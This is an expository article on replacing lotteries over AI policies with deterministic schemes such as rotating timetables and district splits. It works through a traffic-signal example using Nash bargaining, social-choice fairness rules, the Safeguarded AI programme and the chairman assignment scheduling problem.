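# Time-sharing and population splitting as deterministic substitutes for lotteries over AI behavior

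## Lotteries over AI policies and three ways to do without them

When people disagree about how an AI system should behave, they can agree on a few policies, assign a probability to each, and let a lottery pick which one the system runs. A policy here is a complete rule for how the system acts in every situation it may meet. Lotteries are the standard device in bargaining theory because a mixture of two policies can be better for everybody than any single policy on offer. The parties can also mix policies without chance, by running them in turn, running them side by side in different places, or sharing out individual decisions by a fixed rule. Under favourable conditions, each party then receives on average what the lottery would have given it in expectation.

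### Policies, payoffs and the gaps between them

Suppose a city is about to hand its traffic signals to an AI controller. Engineers have verified three policies, meaning they have proved mathematically that each one stays within the city's safety limits. Policy A keeps cars moving on the main roads, policy B favours buses and pedestrians, and policy C is a single compromise between those aims. Residents fall into two groups, both spread across the city. Group 1 mostly drives, and group 2 mostly walks or takes the bus. A group's payoff from a policy is a number for how much the group values a week under that policy. Each group sets its zero at the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail and the old fixed-time signals stay.

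| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Policy B | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Policy C | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| A with probability 3/5, B with 2/5 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. If the city can only pick one policy and stick to it, A, B and C are all on the frontier, since switching from any one to another hurts somebody. On a graph with one group's payoff on each axis, they are three separate points. A finite list of policies always leaves gaps between points, and the parties might prefer divisions of the benefit that fall in those gaps but that no policy on the list delivers.

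If the city holds a lottery that picks A with probability p and B otherwise, group 1 expects 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p, and group 2 expects 9 − 5p. As p goes from 0 to 1, these pairs trace the straight line from B to A. The two payoffs at each point on that line add up to 12, while C's add up to 10, so C lies below the line. Any p between 2/5 and 4/5 gives both groups more than the 5 they get from C. Neither group therefore has a reason to want C once lotteries are available, although it looked like the natural compromise when the city could choose only one policy.

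The mathematician John Nash made this step part of bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) measured each party's preferences with a utility function that is linear in probabilities, so a 3/5 chance of A and a 2/5 chance of B is worth 3/5 of A's utility plus 2/5 of B's. He assumed that the set of available outcomes is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, because the parties can reach any point on the segment with the right "probability combination". He also noted that a fair bargain might use chance to decide which party gains at all.

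### Nash's choice of a point

The line from A to B holds infinitely many mixtures, and the parties still have to choose one. Nash required the choice to meet three conditions:

- No other available point is better for both parties.
- If the parties would choose a point from a large set, they still choose it after losing some of the other options.
- If the set is symmetric between the parties, they get equal payoffs.

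Utility scales have no natural unit, so changing the units must not change the answer either. The only rule that satisfies all these conditions picks the point that maximizes the product of the two payoffs, each measured from the disagreement point. In the traffic example, the product is (3 + 5p)(9 − 5p), which reaches its maximum of 36 at p = 3/5.

The example shows how the proof works. Rescaling both groups' payoffs so that (6, 6) becomes (1, 1) moves A to (4/3, 2/3) and B to (1/2, 3/2). No available point then has coordinates that sum to more than 2. This holds in general, because if such a point existed, some mixture of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but (1, 1) has the highest product of any available point. The whole set therefore fits in a square that is symmetric between the groups and has one side along the line where the coordinates sum to 2. Within the square, (1,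 1) is the only point that gives both groups equal payoffs and can't be improved for both, so the parties choose it. Going back to the real set removes other options but keeps (1, 1), so by the second condition they still choose it.

The two groups' payoffs in the bargain are equal, at 6 each, only because of the units chosen. If group 2's payoffs were measured in units half as large, they would double and the bargain would give (6, 12), but the weights would still be 3/5 on A and 2/5 on B. Choosing the option with the highest total payoff does depend on the units. In the original units, A, B and every mixture of them tie at 12, but after the doubling B has the highest total, with 21 against A's 16.

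Some bargains can be solved without mixing options. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine small goods, and the best trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. That trade is at a corner of the feasible set and maximises the product of their gains on its own. Nine goods allow many possible trades, and the gaps between them are small. The traffic example has only three policies and a wide gap, and without a mixture the product rule would select A and leave group 2 with 4.

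### Drawing once, drawing every week, and not drawing

The city could hold its lottery once and keep the winning policy permanently. This achieves the (6, 6) bargain ex ante, in expected outcomes before the draw, but ex post the parties actually receive either (8, 4) every week or (3, 9) every week.

The city could instead hold a new lottery every week. The averages would then slowly approach (6, 6). Only about 35% of five-week stretches would contain exactly three weeks of A, and about 8% would contain only A. After 100 weeks, A's share would still typically be about five percentage points away from the intended 60%.

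The alternatives keep the lottery's weights but remove the random draw. The target shares are the agreed weights of the policies in the mixture, here 3/5 for A and 2/5 for B. Time-sharing runs different policies in different periods on a fixed or rule-based timetable. If the city repeats the order A, B, A, B, A every five weeks, each group collects 30 per cycle, or 6 a week, compared with 25 per cycle under C.

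Population splitting runs different policies at the same time for different regions or user groups. For example, the city divides itself into five districts with the same mix of residents and runs A in three and B in two. A quota rule divides up individual decisions rather than whole policies, so that each party gets its share over many decisions. Of every five signal changes on which drivers and pedestrians disagree, three favor drivers and two favor pedestrians.

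All of these turn a probability into a frequency, and Nash's linearity assumption does not cover that by itself. It concerns how a party values chances. Whether three weeks in five are worth the same as a 3/5 chance depends on further facts, which have names of their own:

- A party may be impatient. Its discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of a benefit for each period it must wait.
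- One week's policy may leave something behind for the next, such as commuters who have changed their route. This is carry-over.
- The handover state is the condition of the world and the system at the moment one policy takes over from another, e.g. the queues on the roads when B replaces A.
- With districts instead of weeks, the trouble is spillover, the effect of one group's policy on members of another group. A traffic jam in an A district can back up into a B district.

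A timetable also needs a measure of how far behind each policy or party is. This shortfall is the number of turns it should have had so far under its target share, minus the number it has had. If policy B's target share is 2/5 and A gets the first week, B's shortfall after that week is 2/5 of a turn.

### Where the problem comes up in AI

The word "verified" in the example comes from the research programme proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that developers of high-stakes AI systems should supply quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must, because testing alone can miss serious failures. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable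 proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right. For the traffic controller, the world model would cover how cars and pedestrians respond to the lights, and the specification might cap the probability of a collision.

Under this framework, people can disagree about the specification itself and about which policy to choose among those that satisfy it. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally set by "collective deliberation". They also insist that a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising once it has done so. Several quite different policies can then satisfy the same specification, as A, B and C do, and a proof that all three are safe does not settle whether the city should favour drivers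 or pedestrians.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams working on the social side of the programme. One of the open problems it listed was to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" for "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". One approach it suggested was to use reinforcement learning to search the Pareto frontier for a policy that carries out the bargain. ARIA later funded six teams. Its *Safeguarded AI* page about them includes a team led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, which works on combining people's safety preferences using social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions.

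The programme has changed a good deal since. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon provide by default many of the capabilities that ARIA had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme. It also dropped a planned call for applications in which AI controls physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

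Nora Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and judged international agreement on mandatory safety "gatekeepers" less likely than before. The programme still lists bargaining solutions among its concerns, and now explicitly mentions cases where the parties' preferences are only partly known. Transport signalling remains on a long list of possible applications. The programme ends in late 2027, and the only call still open on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page is for cybersecurity, so the research question remains part of the programme but there is no longer a plan to fund a demonstration on something like a traffic network.

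### What goes into the mixture, and in what shares

A mixture of A and B makes group 2 live under A for three weeks in five, which presupposes that group 2 finds A tolerable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brill's project, studies which options a society should consent to before choosing among them. One of its rules, the disapproval veto core, protects minorities by letting a coalition strike out an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer a large enough fraction of the other options to it. That fraction must exceed one minus the coalition's share of the voters.

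In the traffic signal example, the rule can leave both groups worse off. Suppose each group is half the city and each disapproves of its own worst policy. Group 1 prefers two of the three policies to B, and 2/3 is more than 1/2, so it can strike out B. Group 2 can strike out A for the same reason. Only C survives, and both groups get 5 instead of 6.

The outcome changes if the city asks residents to consent to mixtures of A and B as packages instead of to each policy separately. The rule of Dong and colleagues also works on continuous sets, so the candidates can be all the mixtures of A and B. The 3/5 mixture then survives unless more than two-fifths of the city, all from group 2, disapproves of it. The running example assumes that both groups accept both A and B as parts of a mixture.

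The other question is how to compute the shares when nobody has written down a short list of policies. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) treated the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. All parties share these, but each has its own reward function. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. If each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, the set of all policies forms a polytope (a solid with flat sides), and each party's expected payoff is linear on it. The set has no gaps because it already includes random policies.

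Alamdari and colleagues wanted rules that do not depend on the units of anyone's payoffs, a problem shown earlier by doubling group 2's payoffs. They measured volumes of policies, as a voting rule counts candidates, so a policy's rank for a party is the fraction of the polytope's volume that the party likes less. Max-quantile fairness, the rule they found most appealing, picks a policy that every party ranks above at least a fraction q of all policies, for the largest possible q. An algorithm tries a value of q, computes the minimum payoff it implies for each party, checks by linear programming whether any policy meets all the minimums, and then adjusts q. They proved that q can always reach at least 1/e, about 37%, however many parties there are, because the policy at the polytope's centre of gravity achieves this.

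In the traffic example, reduced to a free choice between A and B each week, the rule gives a different answer from Nash's. Group 1 prefers a mixture with probability p on A to a fraction p of all mixtures, and group 2 prefers it to a fraction 1 − p. The largest q that both groups can have is 1/2, at p = 1/2, with payoffs (5.5, 6.5). Alamdari and colleagues also adapted the Borda count, which adds up the parties' rankings, but here every mixture ties because p and 1 − p always sum to one. The target shares therefore depend on which notion of fairness the parties adopt, and 3/5 is right only for parties who accept Nash's conditions.

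They tested the rules in a simulation with five warehouses and an inspector who can visit at most one at a time. Each party loses out when an incident occurs at a warehouse it cares about. With five parties, one per warehouse, maximising the sum of payoffs nearly ignored one party and produced a Gini index of 0.44, where zero is perfect equality. Max-quantile fairness lowered the index to 0.02, and the Borda count did almost as well. With ten parties who cared about random sets of warehouses, the index was 0.20 for the sum, 0.06 for max-quantile and 0.10 for Borda. The researchers made up the rewards and averaged over ten random instances, so the results are evidence about how the rules behave but provide little evidence about real stakeholders.

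These computations generally produce stochastic compromise policies, which are fair in terms of expected payoffs. A controller following the half-and-half policy in the traffic example would in effect toss a coin every week. Running A in odd weeks and B in even weeks would give the two groups the same average payoffs as the coin toss, 5.5 and 6.5, provided that each week's payoff does not depend on the week before.

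## Deciding whether the lottery should be replaced

A lottery and a timetable give the two groups of residents the same average payoffs, so the case for replacing the lottery depends on how far actual outcomes stray from those averages. They stray furthest when the lottery is drawn only once, because group 2 then has a 3/5 chance of getting 4 a week permanently instead of the 6 it bargained for.

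Fresh weekly draws lessen this. Over 50 weeks, A gets 30 turns on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 3/5 × 2/5), or about 3.5. Each extra week of A moves 5 points from group 2 to group 1, so one group typically ends up about 17 points above its expected total of 300 and the other about 17 below. In about 6% of 50-week runs, A's count is off by seven weeks or more. A well-ordered timetable always keeps A's count within half a turn of its target.

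### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Economists have long disagreed about whether a fair lottery treats the loser fairly. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society both rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. He concluded that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with an example that *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) restates. A government can give an indivisible good to one of two identical people or toss a coin for it. Society is indifferent about who gets the good, and expected utility values a lottery at the average of its outcomes, so under Harsanyi's assumptions the coin toss is no better than giving the good to one person directly. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both people a chance. The standard reply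 is that one person gets the good and the other gets nothing either way.

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that giving artificial randomisation a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal sided with Diamond and worked out what his view implies. They replaced expected utility for society with two conditions. If two lotteries are equally good for society, mixing them 1/3 to 2/3 is as good as mixing them 2/3 to 1/3. If individuals also disagree about which of the two is better, an even mixture is better than either. Together with continuity and a Pareto condition, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of individual utilities that favours balance.

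The product of the two groups' payoffs is a function of this kind. A alone scores 32, as does the mixture that puts 1/5 of the weight on A and gives the groups 4 and 8. Mixing those two options evenly puts 3/5 of the weight on A, which is Nash's bargain and scores 36. A timetable with the same average payoffs also scores 36, because the function depends only on expected payoffs. Diamond's argument is a reason to prefer a lottery to an outright award, but not to taking turns, which his example rules out by making the good indivisible.

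The philosopher John Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires choosing at random between candidates for a scarce good, and argued that a utilitarian answer is inadequate. On his account, fairness concerns how well people's claims are met relative to one another, and an equal chance can act as a surrogate when equal claims can't all be met. Oddly, this means that candidates who all get the same amount have been treated with perfect fairness, even if the amount is zero, as *Treating Broome Fairly* shows by quoting two of his papers. By that standard, the city could be perfectly fair while giving neither group anything. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticised Broome for holding that fairness does not itself require satisfying anyone's claim.

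For the traffic signals, the disagreement between Broome and Lazenby matters most. Broome would weigh the fairness of giving people chances against the fairness of what they actually get, and would sometimes give priority to the chances. In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, Lazenby (2014) argues that chances should count only once outcomes are as fair as possible. If Lazenby is right, a city that can rotate its policies fairly shouldn't draw lots. Even if Broome is right, the city has little reason to, because a rota meets the claims themselves and no surrogate is needed. But if the rota had to be lopsided, say because the city could switch policies only once a decade, Broome could prefer equal chances while Lazenby could not.

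### When the parties strike the bargain

The shares the parties choose can also depend on when they evaluate the payoffs. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about rules that, like Nash's, pick a point from a convex set of payoffs. The first covers Pareto optimal rules that are linear, meaning that choosing before an uncertainty is resolved gives the same expected payoffs as waiting. Such a rule must be utilitarian, maximising a weighted sum of payoffs. The second relaxes linearity to concavity, which requires only that choosing early be at least as good for everyone as waiting. A Pareto optimal rule that is concave and meets Nash's condition that removing unchosen options doesn't change the choice must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

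Under Nash's product rule, the outcome can depend on when the groups bargain. Suppose there is an even chance that roadworks next year will leave A as the only workable policy. If the groups wait to find out, they get (8, 4) with roadworks and (6, 6) without, which averages (7, 5). If they bargain now, they get (6, 6) on average, under an agreement that gives group 2 four weeks of B in every five if there are no roadworks. Group 1 therefore wants to wait, while group 2 wants to settle now. Replacing the lottery with a timetable doesn't resolve this disagreement, since the timetable's shares also come from a bargain struck on some date.

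### Expected totals and realised totals

Someone who cares about balance between the groups has to decide whether to balance what the groups expect to get or what they actually get. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) distinguishes the two. Let R be the list of totals that the groups receive over a run, and let W be a function that scores such a list. The utility of expected totals is W(E[R]), and the expected utility of realised totals is E[W(R)]. They are equal if W is a weighted sum. If W is concave, as scores that favour balance often are, E[W(R)] can't be higher than W(E[R]) and may be much lower.

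Peng and colleagues give the example of a robot taxi with three time slots left before it must recharge. It can give three rides in its own neighbourhood, two in the next one, or one in each, since crossing over takes time. If it tossed a coin to choose between the first two plans, the neighbourhoods would expect 1.5 rides and 1 ride. The product of those expected totals is 1.5, compared with 1 for giving one ride in each. But on every run one neighbourhood would get no rides, so the product of the actual totals would always be zero. They point out that a policy can therefore be optimal for the utility of expected totals and still have an expected utility of zero.

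In the traffic example, the product of the two groups' expected payoffs under a single draw is 36. The product of their realised payoffs is 32 with probability 3/5 and 27 with probability 2/5, which averages 30, less than the 32 from installing A without a lottery. With n fresh weekly draws, the expected product of the groups' average payoffs is 36 − 6/n, which is 34.8 for five weeks and 35.9 for fifty. A timetable yields 36 at the end of every cycle. Replacing a single draw with a timetable therefore gains a lot, but replacing weekly draws gains almost nothing if the city looks only at annual averages.

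In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) give traffic control as an example of conflicting objectives. They note that with a nonlinear score, the best policy may have to mix behaviors, either at random or by changing over time. With a single reward that adds up over an unlimited run, some fixed, deterministic policy is always optimal.

### When half the time is not half the benefit

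The timetable's score of 36 is correct only if having B for two weeks in five is worth two-fifths as much as having it permanently. Suppose that 2 of the 9 points group 2 gets from B come from households selling their cars, which they would do only if B were permanent. Each B week in the timetable is then worth 7 to group 2, which averages 3/5 × 4 + 2/5 × 7 = 5.2. Under the single draw, group 2 still gets 6 in expectation, because B would be permanent if it were drawn.

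The timetable's product falls to 31.2, slightly below the 32 from running A all the time. Even the best split, with 13/15 of the time on A, raises it only to 32.3, so a fairly modest loss from interruption removes nearly all the gain from mixing. But the timetable can also beat the lottery. If two good weeks in five are enough for pedestrians to do most of their errands, group 2 gets more than two-fifths of B's extra benefit.

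### One mixture as a lottery, a rota or a budget

One branch of voting theory defines benefit as proportional to time, so half the time gives half the benefit. In *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005), Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong assumed that each person sorts outcomes into good and bad. Their mechanism selects a lottery over outcomes, which they also interpreted as time-shares. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) added a third interpretation, the division of a resource such as money. A person's utility is the total share of the outcomes she likes, whether that share is a probability, a fraction of a TV channel's airtime or a fraction of a budget.

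Aziz and colleagues had frequent, low-stakes decisions in mind, such as when a club should hold its weekly meetings, and they argue that fairness requires a mixture in these cases. In rare, high-stakes votes, a single outcome is ideal and randomising is second best. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out complementarities between outcomes, which makes it less natural for TV programmes or library funding. Households that keep their cars under a part-time B pose a similar problem.

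Their basic guarantee is that each of n people gets an outcome she likes at least 1/n of the time. A stronger one gives every group of like-minded people an outcome they like for a share of the time at least equal to their share of the population. If drivers were 60% of the city and each group liked one policy and disliked the other, the only mixture that would satisfy this is 3/5 A and 2/5 B. Maximising the product of individual utilities meets the stronger guarantee and is efficient, but people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Bogomolnaia and colleagues had proved that no rule can be efficient, be immune to misreporting and guarantee everyone 1/n.

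The mathematics is the same for lotteries and time-shares, but their guarantees differ in value once the draws are made. A minority of 10% with a 10% chance in a single draw will most likely never see its preferred outcome. With ten weekly draws, it still has a 35% chance of losing all ten, whereas a timetable gives it one week in ten.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, face the same choice with language models that write a statement for a group. They score a statement by how likely a model representing each participant would be to write it. For a lottery over statements, they maximise the product of expected utilities. The resulting lottery is in the ex ante core, meaning no coalition could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off and none worse off. When they need a single statement,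 they instead look for the one that is best for the least satisfied participant. If a group drew one statement from the fair lottery and published it, the core guarantee would cover the draw but not the fairness of the published text.

### When to check whether a timetable is fair

In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) define temporal pluralism as a system reflecting different stakeholders' values at different times. The simplest version satisfies each stakeholder for a fair fraction of the time. They compare this with distributional pluralism, where a language model gives each kind of answer as often as the population would, so each query works like a small lottery. They see reason to prefer a more structured approach, such as turn-taking, because some periods may matter more than others.

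Their position paper proposes a scoring scheme with three components:

- The status function gives each stakeholder a number for how good the run has been for them so far.
- The extended aggregation function combines these numbers, across stakeholders and across time, into one score.
- The filter function selects the moments at which the numbers count.

In their illustration, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. A friend's status is how often the group has gone to her preferred type of restaurant, and the filter selects every tenth booking as a point to check everyone's status. The aggregation function multiplies the statuses from all the checks, as if each friend at each check were a separate person. An assistant that neglects one friend early on therefore scores lower, even if it makes up for it later.

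A long-term evaluation uses only the final status, a periodic evaluation uses the status at every p-th step, and an anytime evaluation uses the status at every step. Periodic evaluation suits, for example, a robot that delivers goods in rounds and would look biased halfway through one. For the traffic signals, a group's status can be its average weekly payoff so far. These averages can then be combined with a geometric mean, which is their product rescaled so that results from different numbers of checks are comparable.

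| Evaluation over one cycle | Weeks that count | AAABB | ABABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Periodic, every five weeks | 5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Periodic, every two weeks | 2 and 4 | 5.80 | 5.98 |
| Anytime | 1 to 5 | 5.78 | 5.92 |

After three weeks of AAABB, group 1 has collected 24 points and group 2 has 12. Under ABABA, the gap is never more than 4. The long-term and five-week evaluations do not reflect this difference. Neither order reaches 6 on the anytime evaluation, because one group has to go first, and Klassen and colleagues warn that high anytime scores may be impossible. If the aggregation function took the lowest number instead of the geometric mean, the anytime scores would tie at 4, since group 2's average is 4 after the first week in both orders.

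### How people feel about coin tosses

Parties who resent a draw may not stick to its result, so attitudes to chance matter too. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In one, 119 students read about a hospital with a single intensive-care place and two crash victims, a woman of 69 and the man of 32 who had caused the accident. Of the students asked to judge the arguments for the two victims, 59% thought them equally strong, but only 17% of those asked to choose what to do would toss a coin. In a similar experiment, in which 152 students read about two patients and one kidney, the figures were 53% and 26%.

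The gap was smaller when less was at stake. When two co-authors argued over whose name should come first, 42% saw a tie and 30% accepted a coin toss. When two friends were choosing between a play and a concert, 42% saw a tie and 52% accepted a coin toss. Wording also made a big difference. In the crash scenario, 30% of one group would toss a coin, while 67% of another would "use a random device" and 78% of a third would give both victims an equal chance. Acceptance of a coin toss rose from 23% to 48% when the story stressed that the two doctors were deadlocked.

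Keren and Teigen also cite a large Swiss survey from 1997 in which only 26% of respondents accepted a lottery for choosing nuclear waste sites. People can be more willing to follow a coin in their own affairs. *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny* (2020) describes an online study by Levitt in which undecided people saw a virtual coin toss. Two and six months later, those whose toss came up "change" were more likely to have made the change.

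None of Keren and Teigen's experiments offered taking turns, which would have made no sense in the medical scenarios. Their results are good evidence that people dislike settling grave matters by a coin toss, but they don't show that people prefer taking turns. The closest case is a 1994 experiment by Beattie and colleagues, which Keren and Teigen describe. Participants imagined being a trustee deciding which of two sisters inherits a grand piano, and 63% preferred that someone else toss a coin, while 29% preferred to decide themselves. The sisters could have had the piano in alternate years, but participants weren't given that option. For most residents, a week of slower traffic is probably closer in seriousness to the concert than to the kidney, so their objection to a weekly draw may be mild.

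### The case for keeping the lottery

Some decisions happen once and can't be divided. Keren and Teigen themselves recommend a coin toss for such cases, where the arguments are balanced and only one person can have the good. Choosing an AI policy would be such a decision if the city had to rebuild its junctions to suit it. If the controller is only software, the city can switch policies overnight, and this argument for a lottery has little force.

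A single draw also avoids disputes over which option goes first. With a timetable, group 1 will want to start with A and group 2 with B. The stakes are small, because a group that doesn't get its choice for the first week loses 5 points once, whereas a group that loses a single draw loses 5 points every week. The city can toss a coin for the first week, so that chance is used only where people mind it less. The order becomes a serious issue if the parties are impatient or doubt that the arrangement will last.

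Unpredictability is harder to replace. If a warehouse knows which weeks the safety inspector will skip, it can neglect safety in those weeks, so a published rota can defeat the purpose of inspecting. With traffic, predictability mostly helps, because commuters and bus companies can plan around it. But it also lets hauliers move deliveries into A weeks, so the payoffs would no longer match those the groups bargained over.

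Lotteries are also hard to influence by lobbying. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, defended them after Brighton and Hove caused a public outcry by using one to allocate school places. He argued that when people have equal claims, a lottery is better than an auction because it excludes unjust influences. Keren and Teigen found some support for this. When the doctor allocating the kidney was related to one of the patients, the average acceptability rating of the coin toss rose from 3.7 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A timetable that follows a published rule can exclude influence almost as well, provided that nobody can swap the weeks afterwards.

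### When replacement is worth considering

A timetable or another deterministic method is worth considering under these conditions:

- The decision recurs, or the parties can reverse it cheaply enough to take turns.
- Each party values its turns roughly in proportion to their number. In the car example, losing 2 of B's 9 points was enough to make the agreed timetable worse than A alone.
- The alternative is a single draw or a handful of draws, or the parties care about fairness along the way. Compared with 50 weekly draws judged only at the end, a timetable raises the expected product by just 0.12.
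- Nobody can exploit advance knowledge of the schedule at the others' expense.
- The parties have agreed on the shares, and on whether new information reopens the bargain.
- A group's average is a reasonable guide to how its members fare, which it isn't for a pedestrian who only goes out in A weeks.

If the choice is irreversible, the parties have to draw lots or pick one policy outright. If the only obstacle to time-sharing is its predictability, they can fix the totals and draw the order at random within each cycle. A then gets exactly three weeks in every five, and nobody knows in advance which three, although anyone who has been counting can predict the last week of each cycle.

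## Drawing up a timetable that meets agreed shares

Once the city has settled on 3/5 for A and 2/5 for B, it has to decide which policy runs in which week. Ten orders give A three weeks in five, and they differ in how far a policy falls behind its agreed share before the five weeks are over. If the residents value early weeks more than late ones, the order also changes how much each group gets in total.

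### The chairman assignment problem

Mathematicians call this task the chairman assignment problem. Several states form a union, and every year one of them supplies the chairman. Each state has a weight, and the weights add up to one. After any number of years, each state's count of chairmen should be as close as possible to its weight times the number of years. For the city, the states are policies and the years are weeks. The usual measure of a timetable is its largest deviation, which is the biggest gap at any point between the number of turns any policy has had and the number it was due.

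| Week | Policy | Turns due to A | Turns A has had | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | B | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | A | 1.8 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | B | 2.4 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | A | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A negative shortfall means a policy is ahead. The largest deviation in ABABA is 0.4 turns, and no order does better, because opening with A puts A 0.4 turns ahead and opening with B puts B 0.6 turns ahead. In AAABB, the deviation reaches 1.2 turns after three weeks.

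With two policies, the deviation never has to exceed half a turn, whatever the shares. The city can keep A's count at the whole number nearest its target, because the target rises by less than one turn a week and the nearest whole number therefore rises by at most one. With three or more policies, the nearest whole numbers may not add up to the number of weeks, so the deviation can exceed half a turn.

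Harald Niederreiter posed the general question in 1972, and H. G. Meijer settled it a year later. With k policies, some timetable keeps every deviation within 1 − 1/(2k − 2) turns, and no smaller bound works for every set of shares. The bound is 1/2 for two policies, 3/4 for three and 5/6 for four, and it is always less than one turn. Meijer's proof refined an earlier one by Robert Tijdeman, but neither proof showed how to construct the timetable. Tijdeman supplied a method in 1980, according to Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2025), *A Dynamical View of Tijdeman's Solution of the Chairman Assignment Problem*.

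*Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (Liu and Reis, 2025) gives a small example in which three policies, with shares that change between periods, force a deviation of 3/4 of a turn. The shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the first period, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the second. If one of the first two policies runs in the first period, it is immediately 3/4 of a turn ahead. If the third policy runs instead, the other two are each due 3/4 of a turn by the end of the second period, but only one of them can have run, so at least one is 3/4 of a turn behind.

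### Choosing the next policy

Each week, Tijdeman's rule first excludes any policy that another turn would put further ahead than the bound allows. It then picks, from those left, the policy that would be the first to fall behind by the full bound if it kept waiting. A waiting policy's shortfall grows by its share each week, so the number of weeks it has left is the bound minus its current shortfall, divided by its share.

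For shares of 3/5 and 2/5, the bound is 1/2 and the first step is enough to fill every week. Running B in week 1 would put it 0.6 weeks ahead of its share, which is over the bound, so A runs. Running A again in week 2 would put it 0.8 weeks ahead, so B runs. Repeating this check for weeks 3 to 5 gives the timetable ABABA.

A simpler rule is to run whichever policy has the largest shortfall at the start of each week. It also produces ABABA if A wins the tie that opens each cycle. If B wins the tie, the rule produces BAABA, with a largest deviation of 0.6.

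The two rules can disagree when there are three policies. Suppose the city replaces B with a bus policy and a pedestrian policy, each with a share of 1/5. After A and the bus policy have had one week each, the pedestrian policy is 0.4 turns short and A is 0.2 turns short. Under the simple rule, the city runs the pedestrian policy next, and A falls 0.8 turns behind, which is more than Tijdeman's limit of 3/4. Under Tijdeman's rule, the city runs A in the third week, because A's shortfall grows three times as fast and would reach the limit first. No policy is then ever more than 0.6 turns ahead of or behind its share.

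Counting the coming week's share as already owed fixes this case. A is then owed 0.8 and the pedestrian policy 0.6, so A runs. This version of the largest-shortfall rule has a worst-case deviation of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k for k policies. That equals Tijdeman's figure for two policies but is higher than his for three (0.83 versus 0.75) and for ten (1.93 versus 0.94).

The weaker guarantee also covers shares that change from week to week without notice. Coppersmith, Nowicki and colleagues (2005) proved in *The Optimality of the On-Line Greedy Algorithm* that no rule can guarantee a tighter bound in that setting. In their argument, an opponent sets the shares each week by dividing the next turn equally among the policies that have not yet run, starting with all k. After k − 1 weeks, one policy has still not run, and it is due 1/k + 1/(k − 1) + … + 1/2 turns. The simple rule is therefore a sensible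 choice for a city that expects to revise its shares often, though a city with fixed shares and several policies can do better with Tijdeman's rule.

A timetable should also recover from interruptions. Huang and Tian (2026), in *Primitive Periods in Greedy Chip-Firing Games*, proved that the largest-shortfall rule eventually settles into a repeating cycle from any starting shortfalls, as long as the shares are fractions. The cycle is as short as the shares permit and gives each policy exactly its share. For shares of 3/5 and 2/5, it lasts five weeks. If an emergency keeps the city on A for the first three weeks, B is 1.2 turns short. Under the rule, the city then runs B for two weeks and resumes ABABA. The theorem extends to a wider family of rules that includes Tijdeman's.

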